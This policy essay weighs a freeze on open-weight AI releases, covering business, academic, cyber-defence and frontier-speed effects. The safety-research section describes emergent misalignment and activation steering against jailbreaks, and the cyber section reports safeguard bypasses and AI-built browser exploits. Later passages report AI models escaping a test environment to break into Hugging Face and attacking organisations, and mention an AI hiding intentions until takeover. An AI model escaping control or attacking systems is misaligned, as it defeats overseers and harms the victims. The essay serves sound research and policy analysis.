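A business would lose very little on the first day of a freeze. Its model would still run, its host could still sell access, and its staff could still fine-tune the weights. Even the best open models already trail closed ones in professional work. Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 rating points on GDPval-AA, a test of such work, so graders should prefer its answer about 63% of the time. A company that uses K3 has presumably accepted that gap because of K3's price or the control it offers.

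The loss would grow with every open release the freeze prevented. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The table applies that rate, and the average gap of 8 points Epoch AI found for 2026, to a company whose model scores 50% on a test like WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, when the freeze begins. This assumes that the company doesn't improve its model and that continued releases would have kept the gap at 8 points.

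| Time since the freeze began | Company's old model | Best open model without a freeze | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| One year | 50% | 75% | 85% |
| Two years | 50% | 90% | 95% |

Hobbyists and businesses would lose the difference between the second and third columns, which grows from zero to 25 points after one year and 40 after two. Fine-tuning would reduce this loss, and a test with a steeper slope would show more of it in the first year.

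A company that uses open models only to sort invoices might never notice a freeze, but a software company probably would within a year. After two years, most companies would probably have moved their hardest work to closed models and kept the old open ones for routine jobs. The half of developers who already use both kinds could do this fairly easily.

Those who now use only open models would have a harder choice. Some may have chosen them for their price and could afford to switch to closed ones. Others, such as a hospital or a defence supplier, may be unable to send their data to an outside company. Unless a closed developer agreed to install its model on their servers, they would be stuck with the open models available when the freeze began.

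## What a freeze would deny academic researchers

A business can often replace an open-weight model with a closed one by paying more. Many academic researchers can't, because their experiments involve examining a model's internals, changing it in ways its developer doesn't offer, or testing exactly the same version years later.

### Which research needs weights

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) analysed 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed the weights of an open language model. The sample was drawn from well-cited papers that named one of eight model families in the title or abstract, and it excludes papers that only mentioned the model or only asked it questions. A paper can count in several rows of the table.

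| What researchers did with the model | Share of papers | Possible through a closed model's API? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned it | 67% | Partly |
| Examined its internal workings | 27% | Very little |
| Compressed it | 27% | No |
| Modified it in other ways | 16% | No |
| Continued its general training on large amounts of text | 8% | No |
| Combined it with other models | 8% | No |
| Tested it on different hardware | 1% | No |

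Some closed developers sell fine-tuning, but scientists can learn little from it. OpenAI's service accepted up to 512 megabytes of data, offered a handful of settings and reported three measures of progress during training. Researchers could use it to change a model, but could not see what had changed inside the model or test a new training method.

Prompting a model doesn't require its weights. Researchers prompt models to test them on benchmarks, check them for bias, label data or write training examples for other models. In a comparison sample, all 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 involved prompting, and Miller and colleagues had to run a separate search to find eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model. Researchers who only prompt would lose little in a freeze, because they could keep using the newest closed models.

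Experiments are harder to replicate exactly without a model's weights, even if they only involve prompting. One team that tested ChatGPT on mathematics through OpenAI's website couldn't find out which version had answered. If a developer retires a version, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment. During a freeze, researchers could still repeat experiments on any weights they had kept, but repeating experiments on newer models would depend on the developer keeping the same version available.

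### How many papers use open-weight models

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million full-text papers for the names of language models. It then used trained classifiers to remove names that meant something else (such as "solar" in a paper about energy), models that were mentioned but not used, and statements about using ChatGPT to help write the paper. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

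Papers that use one model family are mostly applied work, while papers that use several mostly compare models. The table gives the shares for the first half of 2026, and its last column combines the two groups.

| Model family | Papers using one family (16,125) | Papers using several (29,000) | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% | 48% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% | 18% |
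| Gemma, from Google | 1.9% | 14.6% | 10% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% | 72% |

These figures count papers that use open-weight models, whether or not the research needs the weights. A sociologist who sends questions to Qwen through an API counts the same as an engineer who examines its weights. The figures also group models by family, and Alibaba has kept some of its largest Qwen models closed, so some of the papers counted may have used a closed model. The classifier that separates use from mention was right 89% of the time.

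Researchers in China rely far more on Chinese open-weight models than others do. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that among 2026 papers that used a single model family, 37.1% of those from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. The latter group used other open-weight models twice as often as Chinese ones (18.5%). American and European releases therefore matter more to researchers outside China than their leaderboard rankings suggest.

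American and Chinese researchers also use models from each other's countries. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) reports WIRED's analysis of more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Llama was a key element in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, and more than 60 papers by American authors used Qwen.

Other counts cover different periods and kinds of model. *Position* (2025), a paper about language models in healthcare, searched the titles and abstracts of preprints posted up to June 2024. Of the 6,198 that named a specific language model, 52% named an open one. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) began with 1,629 models of all kinds and used a language model to classify the sentences around 1.4 million citations of them. It found that 78% of the models scientists had adopted since 2019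 were open. Most of these were vision models, which analyse images, so the figure is weaker evidence about language models.

Trišović and colleagues also come closer to measuring who needs access to weights. Scientists fine-tuned or otherwise customised the model in 40% of cases where they adopted an open model, compared with 18% for closed models. Up to 2023, use of closed models was growing much faster, but from a very low base. Among language models the trend has since reversed. GPT's share of papers involving only one model family fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026.

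### Safety studies that used open weights

One of the best-known recent discoveries in AI safety began with a closed model. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, it gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did.

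Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested, such as for teaching. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

"Emergent Misalignment" found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers needed open weights to study how this behaviour develops during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on secure or insecure code and tested it every ten training steps, measuring both the answers it produced and the probability it gave to harmful ones. These probabilities began to differ between the secure-code and insecure-code models after about 40 steps. The models had already begun to differ in how they wrote code, and they kept improving at their tasks afterwards, so a developer could not simply stop training after the model had learned the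 task but before it had learned the bad behaviour.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned the base version of the Qwen model. It became misaligned too, which ruled out assistant training as the sole cause.

Other teams have reproduced the effect in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. Models trained on bad medical, risky financial or dangerous sports advice gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found rates of 27% to 35% in three models fine-tuned on such topics. A model with half a billion weights runs on an ordinary laptop, so a student can study the effect without a grant.

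The blog post *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)* describes a failed attempt that used the same Qwen model and training settings, but the model started answering everything with code. The author used QLoRA, which keeps the model compressed during fine-tuning, and this may explain the difference. Anyone can check this explanation because the weights are public.

Anthropic has its own closed models, but a study from its fellowship programme and MATS, another training programme, used three open ones: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers asked each model to play 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and recorded its internal activity. In all three models, this activity varied most with how closely the character resembled a helpful assistant, a dimension the researchers called the Assistant Axis. When they pushed a model's activity away from the assistant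 end, it took on other identities more readily.

They then used the axis to prevent harmful behaviour. Let h be the model's activity at one layer, v the axis (with length 1), and p the position of h along the axis. If p falls below a threshold τ, the method moves the activity back to the threshold:

new h = h + (τ − p) × v

If τ is 10 and p is 7, for example, the method adds three units along the axis, and if p is already above 10, it changes nothing. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) explains that the correction has to be made at several layers at once to be useful. The correction roughly halved the rate of harmful answers to prompts designed to get around the models' safeguards, without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability.

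*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applied the method to the same Qwen model and found that thresholds based on English answers don't carry over to other languages.

This work belongs to the same line of research as Anthropic's earlier "Persona vectors" experiments, in which researchers searched Qwen and Llama for vectors corresponding to character traits. Betley and colleagues report that adding or subtracting these vectors can change how misaligned a fine-tuned model becomes. An ordinary API doesn't allow any of this work.

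### Whether old weights would be enough

Many scientists already rely on old models. Trisović and colleagues found that the average model was more than three years old when linguists and chemists published work that used it, and six years old when physicists did. Nearly three-quarters of the models that scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion weights. A physicist who uses such a model might not notice a freeze for years.

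AI researchers use old models too. OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019, and about half of the 100 GPT-2 papers that Miller and colleagues reviewed needed its weights. The Assistant Axis study used models that were 9 to 19 months old when the study came out, and the follow-up on languages used one of them ten months later.

Llama has had no new version since April 2025, so its use gives some idea of how quickly researchers abandon a model family after its last release. Among papers that compare several families, Llama's share fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in the first half of 2026. Many of the researchers who stopped using Llama had newer open-weight models to move to, which they would not have during a freeze.

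The case against relying on old weights is strongest in safety research, because some problems get worse as models improve. Emergent misalignment almost never appeared in weaker models, but it appeared in about 20% of answers from GPT-4o and 50% from the newer GPT-4.1. Researchers with only small, old models could have discovered the effect but would have underestimated it. They might have extrapolated from the Qwen and Llama families, where the effect grew with model size, but Gemma did not follow the same pattern.

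Researchers also can't use old weights to study a kind of model that didn't exist when the freeze began. Tests for emergent misalignment in reasoning models, for example, have used Qwen3-32B and the smaller versions of DeepSeek's R1. All these models came out in 2025, so a freeze that began in December 2024 would have prevented the experiments.

The evidence that small models hold scientists back is weaker outside AI research. Trisović and colleagues found that, after accounting for year and field, papers using a model with ten times as many weights received 1.2 times as many citations. But well-funded groups can run large models more easily, and they may get more citations for other reasons.

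### When research depends on one family

Researchers can draw wrong conclusions by testing too few models, even when many are available. By 2025, Qwen had become the standard choice for open research on reinforcement learning in mathematics, where a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct rewards with increasingly useless ones. The table shows how much Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

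| What the training rewarded | Improvement in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, but on Qwen they produced almost three-quarters of the improvement that correct rewards did. Llama and Olmo 2 models gained little from useless rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues found that two recently published training methods also worked well on Qwen but often failed on other model families. They advised researchers to test such methods on several families.

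They suspected that training was bringing out habits Qwen already had. Before the training, the model wrote out Python code in about 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right and 28.0% of the others. After training, it wrote code at least 90% of the time. If the two success rates had stayed the same, this change would have raised its overall score by about eight points:

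before: 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 ≈ 49.4%

after: 0.90 × 60.9 + 0.10 × 28.0 ≈ 57.6%

So the move to code probably accounts for less than half of the 21.4 points. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* explains how random rewards could have such an effect. The training method limits how far each update can change the model, and this limit happens to favour what the model already tends to do.

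Memorised test questions are another possible explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the Qwen model, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the useless rewards make Qwen retrieve stored answers. The improvements also largely disappeared on a 2025 competition held after the models were trained. But a third group of researchers found gains in other model families too, and *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open.

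Critics say the original result was exaggerated. *Spurious Rewards*, a summary by the research team at the chip company Graphcore, notes that the untrained model may really score 64.3%, not 49.4%. Random rewards would then have added only 6.5 points, and correct ones 14.2. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training. This criticism makes random rewards less impressive, but it also shows how easily researchers who work mainly with one model can misjudge it.

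A freeze would not have prevented the discovery of this problem, because the Llama and Olmo models needed for comparison were already public. It would even remove one source of error, since no open model in its original form could have been trained on benchmark questions written after the freeze. But researchers would have no new model families for comparison, so they could easily mistake a pattern shared by all the old families for a general law.

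Fully open models can help settle such disputes. Ai2 publishes Olmo's training data and copies of the model saved during training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared an Olmo 2 copy from the end of its main training with one from 5 billion tokens into the next stage. Both received the same sample answers and the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed, so the cause had to be something the model learned between the two copies. Researchers can examine the training data from that interval, which they can't do with Qwen.

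### What could replace new open weights

Closed companies could use existing technology to let outside researchers experiment on their models without handing over the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, led by Northeastern University with a $9 million federal grant, lets researchers read and change the activity of large open models on shared servers. Miller and colleagues think closed companies limit such access partly to protect trade secrets. OpenAI, for example, gave Betley and colleagues free computing credits, but they studied the training process in detail on Qwen.

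Supervised access could continue during a freeze because it doesn't require publishing weights, but in a war it would probably be limited to a few vetted people. A ban on foreign nationals, like the one in the June 2026 order to Anthropic, would exclude many doctoral students at American universities. Researchers would also lose some independence, because a company could refuse projects that might embarrass it.

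Publicly funded models would give researchers more freedom. The Swiss consortium that Mozilla praises for releasing everything calls its model Apertus. The largest version has 70 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, its training took about:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If a chip performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice and rents for $2 an hour, this would take about 4.4 million chip-hours and cost about $9 million. Olmo Hybrid, which has 7 billion weights and was trained on 6 trillion tokens, would cost about $350,000 to train on the same assumptions. Salaries, data and failed experiments would add a lot to both figures. In 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to Ai2's work on open models for science.

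Public money could therefore pay for new small models throughout a freeze, but not for models near the frontier. Even Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, would cost about $50 million in computing to train at these rates.

The form of the freeze would determine whether projects like Olmo and Apertus could continue. A freeze on all American weights would stop Ai2 from publishing Olmo. Switzerland could continue with Apertus if it stayed out of the freeze, but it would still need chips from abroad. If the freeze applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, both projects could continue, since Apertus used about a sixteenth of that. Such a threshold would protect academic research and reduce security little, because the weights of much stronger models are already public.

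A research exemption would let developers share new weights with approved universities. It could build on a proposal by Özcan and colleagues to tie a release's openness to how safe the model has proved to be. But the first LLaMA leaked under a similar arrangement, and a wartime government would probably allow only a few secure laboratories to take part. To run a model the size of Kimi K3, each laboratory would need guarded machines with no internet connection and about sixteen H200 chips. The chips alone would cost roughly half a million dollars at $30,000 apiece. Scientists outside these laboratories could not check the results.

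### From a research paper to Kimi K3

Companies also benefit from academic research. One example is a design called Gated DeltaNet. Most language models use attention, which compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. Gated DeltaNet instead keeps a memory of fixed size, so doubling the length of the text only doubles the work.

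The memory is a grid of numbers, S. For each token, the model computes a key k, which works like a label, and a value v, the information to store under it. It then updates the memory:

new S = α × S × (I − β × k × kᵀ) + β × v × kᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves S unchanged when the two are multiplied, and kᵀ is k written as a row. The part in brackets erases what was stored under the key, and the last part writes the new value. The model computes β, which controls how completely the new value replaces the old one, and α, which controls how much of the older memory is kept. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), by researchers at MIT and Nvidia, combined this replacement method with the gradual forgetting used in an earlier design, Mamba2.

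In Interconnects, Lambert traces how labs built on Gated DeltaNet. Moonshot developed a related design, Kimi Delta Attention, and described it in a paper on its Kimi Linear model. Ai2 used Gated DeltaNet in Olmo Hybrid, which Lambert worked on. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that the model matched the accuracy of Olmo 3 7B on a broad knowledge test with significantly fewer training tokens. In July 2026, about 19 months after the Gated DeltaNet paper, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which uses Kimi Delta Attention. The design was one of several changes that made K3 more efficient than Kimi K2.

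Under a freeze, Moonshot could probably still have read about the idea in a published paper, since researchers can test a new design by training small models from scratch. Old weights can also be enough. In 2022, university researchers used GPT-2, then three years old, to demonstrate a faster way to compute attention that other developers widely adopted.

Developers would lose more of the research that requires their latest models. If Moonshot had kept K3's weights private, academics could have read about Kimi Delta Attention and tried it in small models, but they could not have looked for faults that appear only at K3's size.

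## Whether a freeze would buy time for defence or slow the frontier

Researchers, businesses and hobbyists would all lose something in a freeze. The main argument for accepting those losses is that a freeze would give people more time to protect themselves against the misuse of AI. It has four steps:

1. Dangerous abilities appear first in closed models.
2. Open-weight models spread the same abilities some months later, without effective safeguards.
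3. Defenders use the months in between to fix weaknesses.
4. A freeze makes this interval longer.

Nearly all the evidence for these steps concerns cyberattacks. Biological weapons worry some people more, but there is much less public evidence about them.

### Whether closed models come first

The most capable models in cyber have consistently been closed since AISI began its tests in 2023. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol were far above the earlier trend in cyber skills, and that Anthropic and OpenAI gave only approved users full access to those skills. Open-weight models have recently taken about four to seven months to catch up with closed ones.

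Closed models may not always reach new capabilities before open ones, because the order depends on who trains the best models. Nathan Lambert, who supports open weights, writes in Interconnects that an open-weight model alone at the frontier would pose serious risks. Defenders would get no warning in that case, or if a closed company kept a dangerous model secret.

### Whether safeguards survive publication

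The safeguards on open-weight models mostly don't prevent misuse. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but others have found similar weaknesses in open-weight models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes a CAISI test in which one DeepSeek model agreed to every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

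More careful developers have the same problem. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety tests, and people have since published hundreds of versions without its safeguards, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's limits (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

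The harm a model without safeguards can do is limited by its abilities. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but GLM-5.3 never completed the other 10 attacks.

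### Attacks built from security fixes

Software developers often publish a security fix in their source code before users receive it as an update. An attacker can work out from the fix which flaw it repairs, then attack people who don't have the update yet. Security specialists call this delay the patch gap. Few attackers could exploit it in the past, because the work took a lot of time and skill.

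Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could use the Firefox browser's security fixes to build attacks. They gave it up to 48 hours and only information that was public when each version came out. The model built a working attack for each of the six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on the user's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

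The $1,000 doesn't include preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including building a realistic test environment. Spread over six versions, $100,000 is about $17,000 each, which a criminal group might still find cheap. They spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome without success. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

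Closed models could do this earlier. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 Firefox fixes, the model built eight working attacks. GLM-5.3 gives a similar ability to anyone who downloads it, and a freeze on new releases would not undo that. A freeze now would also be too late to keep Kimi K3.1 Pro from attackers. Ament and colleagues expected that it might be better at such work, and Moonshot published its weights in November.

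### What defenders did with their head start

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. After one month, Anthropic reported that the companies had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the new model and much better techniques for directing models and filtering out false alarms.

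Finding a flaw protects users only once they have the fix. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objected that companies had patched almost none of the flaws in Anthropic's report, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. After five months, the security company VulnCheck found many discrepancies in Project Glasswing's public record, though it still considers AI very useful for finding flaws. Defenders did use the time before GLM-5.3 came out, but outsiders can't tell how much safer most software had become by then.

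The Firefox attacks suggest that the speed of updates now matters as much as the number of flaws found. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, so a developer who publishes 400 fixes but delivers them slowly may put users in more danger for a while. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week. Ament and colleagues think even that may be too slow, and advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to deliver them.

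### How much time a freeze would add

Defenders in Project Glasswing received Mythos Preview on 7 April, a little under five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. If every country had stopped publishing weights on 1 August, the defenders' head start would have reached about eight months (240 days) by 3 December and would still have been growing.

This overstates the benefit, because a freeze would not have stopped Z.ai from selling access to GLM-5.3. Ament and colleagues paid to use the model through APIs and presented their work as a security exercise, and no supplier, including Z.ai, refused it. The added months would have been worth much less if Z.ai had kept selling access to attackers.

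Other countries could also release new open-weight models, so a freeze by the United States alone would give defenders almost no extra time. Even under a worldwide freeze, attackers could train models that are already public further for cyberattacks, so some new abilities would still spread, though more slowly.

Extra months help most where defenders can finish the work in months, as Mozilla can with a browser. Replacing old equipment in hospitals or power stations can take years. A few more months might make little difference there, but a freeze of several years could help.

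### Whether defenders need open models too

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a technology industry open letter dated 24 July 2026, argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that many independent teams will find and fix more flaws than a few companies can. It acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified copies are hard to trace. It recommends that the government help startups and researchers get computing power and avoid premature restrictions on open models. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, 179 companies signed the letter at first, and Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX joined later.

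Many of the signatories would lose business in a freeze because they sell chips, rent out servers or build products on cheap open models. Some evidence still supports their argument. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them high-severity or critical, according to Axios. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its own breach after closed models refused to help. Stout argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, but small local models could cheaply check them for signs of an attack.

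However, defenders would keep the open models they already had, and those may be good enough to review logs or spot fraudulent emails. A freeze would most harm defenders who need the newest abilities and can't get them from a closed company, such as a volunteer who maintains a widely used program. According to the programming blog jyn.dev, Glasswing and Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme, became paid products after their initial funding.

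In a July post on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more. He considers the opposite at least as likely and gives biology as his main example. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, but developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. This is a good reason not to assume that findings about browsers apply to viruses. But neither his post nor the letter includes a measurement of which side gains more, and Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about the overall balance.

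### Theft and misuse of closed models

Keeping weights private does not always keep a model under control. AW Signals (2026), a news digest, cites a TechCrunch report that unauthorised users gained access to Mythos in April, while Anthropic was still restricting it to selected partners. Companies can also lose control of their own models. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment before breaking into Hugging Face. Just Security reports that Anthropic's models later turned out to have attacked three organisations in a similar way.

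In these cases the companies could still block users or switch off the model once they discovered the problem. They couldn't do that if someone stole the weights. A freeze would make theft more tempting, because thieves could no longer wait a few months for a free equivalent. Companies with closed models would then need better security than they do now.

### Whether to act before the first disaster

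Lambert thinks the existing lag is a "natural buffer", because people can see what closed models do several months before anyone can download an equivalent. He wrote in July that even an open-weight Mythos would have done relatively little harm at that point, but he expects much stronger models to be more dangerous.

He opposes heavy restrictions partly because he fears they would lead people to think they no longer had to prepare. Open models would eventually reach the same abilities, legally or not, and society would be no better defended. He would prefer a large government effort to build independent expertise in testing models and studying new risks. His company, Interconnects AI, signed the July letter.

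Nobody has tested the prediction that a freeze would make defenders complacent. It might instead make them more alert, since a government taking such a drastic step would signal that the danger is real. But Lambert is right that extra months have no value if defenders don't use them. A government could reduce the problem by setting an end date and publishing what it expects software companies to fix by then.

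Scott Alexander takes a neutral position in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He values open weights because they are the only kind of AI that a user can truly own, but he doubts that they will remain acceptable in the long run. He expects closed models to give about six months' warning of a danger. He also thinks the public resists measures to prevent a disaster but reacts strongly after a small one. He therefore argues that AI safety advocates should not use up their political influence on a ban now, but save it for dangers that may come without a small disaster first, such as a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it can take over.

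He applies the same reasoning to biological attacks, arguing that AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the government will have time to react after the first deaths. He also gives the best counterargument, which is that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attack between those two points.

A ban passed after the first attack could not recall the open-weight model that the attacker had used, or any other published by then. Waiting for an attack before acting is therefore safe only if none of those models could cause a much larger disaster, even after further training. That seems a reasonable assumption for ordinary cybercrime, where the damage is spread over many small incidents. It is much riskier for viruses that spread from person to person.

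### Testing every capable model

Several participants in the debate would rather test models before release than stop releases altogether. Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous abilities a public good. He also argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them. He asks for three other measures:

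- The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.
- It should stop the industrial-scale distillation of American models.
- Developers should have to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that declined to sign the July letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). *Regulate, Don't Ban* suggests that the company wants to remove its Chinese competitors indirectly, by accusing them of distillation. Anthropic would benefit from weaker competitors, but in his post Amodei asks for action against distillation and does not ask for a ban on the resulting models.

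The same article supports his call for testing. It would open the American market to any model that passed, wherever the model came from, and would ideally have an international agency that included China run the tests. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* also begins with testing, and estimates that a capable American testing body would cost $60 million a year. But its author expects that no Chinese model would pass, and wants the United States to hold back Chinese developers in any case.

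Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Testers also have to consider how people might modify the model. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy to do harmful things and concluded that this version was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues want common standards for release decisions, with stricter conditions for more capable models, because developers now make these decisions for themselves.

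Mandatory testing would, in practice, freeze the release of models that fail. MacCarthy favours this approach and would enforce it through the companies that host models. Testing would spare the small models that hobbyists and academics use. But it would be less reliable than a full freeze, because testers can miss an ability that someone later brings out with better tools or more training.

### Whether open weights slow down the frontier

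A freeze might also change how quickly closed models improve. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" in a 17 July post that onusoz (2026) reproduces. He meant that they slow AI development by discouraging companies from investing in it.

Lambert agrees that strong open models slow the frontier, because they force closed companies to accept lower profit margins, which leaves them less to spend on their next models. Investors also expect lower future profits, so the companies can raise less money. Lambert welcomes the delay because it gives society more time to deal with new abilities. If he and Ball are right, a freeze would raise closed companies' profits and speed up the frontier.

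Figures from one company give an idea of the amounts involved. Vercel runs a gateway that passes customers' requests to many models. According to Wing VC's *Kimi*, open-weight models handled 29% of the tokens there but received under 4% of the spending. Suppose that all these customers switched to closed models. If they kept their budgets the same, closed companies' revenue on the gateway would rise by about 4%:

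4 / 96 ≈ 4%

If they instead bought the same number of tokens at the average price of closed models, it would rise by about 41%:

29 / 71 ≈ 41%

The true figure would probably be much closer to 4%, because many customers use open models only for work that isn't worth a higher price. Others would keep using old open models, at least at first. But the calculation leaves out how open models affect the prices of closed ones, which nobody has measured.

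Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out one limit on that effect. Free weights still cost money to run, so a company can't offer them as a free service for long. Stout also doubts that open models deter investment much. Linux, a free operating system, copied many functions of Windows, yet companies built Android and much of cloud computing on it. He argues that free substitutes are little threat if customers still pay for frontier abilities. In his view, Ball can't claim both that the frontier is valuable and that open weights will destroy investment in it. But open models could reduce that investment without destroying it.

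The opposing view is that a freeze would slow the frontier. onusoz answered Ball with a sarcastic post implying that cartels hold progress back and shared science speeds it up. The July letter similarly says that open weights increase competition and therefore innovation. On this view, closed companies under a freeze would have fewer outside ideas to copy and less reason to hurry. Gated DeltaNet did spread through open research, but it is evidence only that sharing helps developers of open models. A freeze would also leave papers available, and closed companies would still compete with one another.

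Past progress doesn't settle whether a freeze would slow the frontier. By Epoch AI's index, frontier progress sped up in 2024, even though open models stayed only months behind. Open weights didn't prevent that speedup, but without them it might have been larger or smaller.

Investors could react to a freeze within days, while an idea like Gated DeltaNet can take more than a year to reach a leading model. A short freeze would therefore be more likely to speed up frontier progress slightly than to slow it. After several years, the loss of shared research could matter more.

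Even a small speed-up would give defenders less time to prepare. Suppose closed models would otherwise gain a dangerous ability in 12 months. If the frontier moved 10% faster, they would gain it in about 11 months (12 / 1.1). Defenders would have one month less for closed models, though probably much longer before anyone could download an equivalent.

### How a war would change the balance

In a war between the United States and China, each side could attack with models that its laboratories had never published. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. A freeze would give American defenders no extra time against such a model. It would still keep new abilities from criminals and smaller states, and this would matter more when hospitals and power companies were already under attack.

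Secrecy about software flaws would become more valuable, and governments would press developers to hide fixes until they could deliver them. That would be difficult for open-source projects with contributors in both countries. Governments might also keep some flaws secret to use in their own attacks, and a longer interval would not make software with those flaws safer.

In a war, testing would lose much of its value as an alternative to a freeze. Amodei says testing has to be global to work, which means China would have to take part. He thinks that might be possible for biological weapons, since China doesn't want terrorists to have them either. This shared interest would survive a war, but the American and Chinese governments would be unlikely to show each other their models. The United States and Britain could keep testing models together, as they did with Kimi K3, but they could not make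 a Chinese developer hold back a model that failed.

The arguments for waiting would also weaken. Alexander advises waiting because acting early would meet political resistance, and a wartime government would face much less of it. People under attack would be less likely to think a freeze had solved the problem.

War would probably make Ball's argument less important too. Governments would pay for frontier models whether or not they were profitable, so protecting closed companies from open competition would add little. Restrictions on papers and travel would reduce shared research even without a freeze on weights. The pace of AI progress would depend far more on military spending and on whether chips still arrived from Taiwan than on a freeze.
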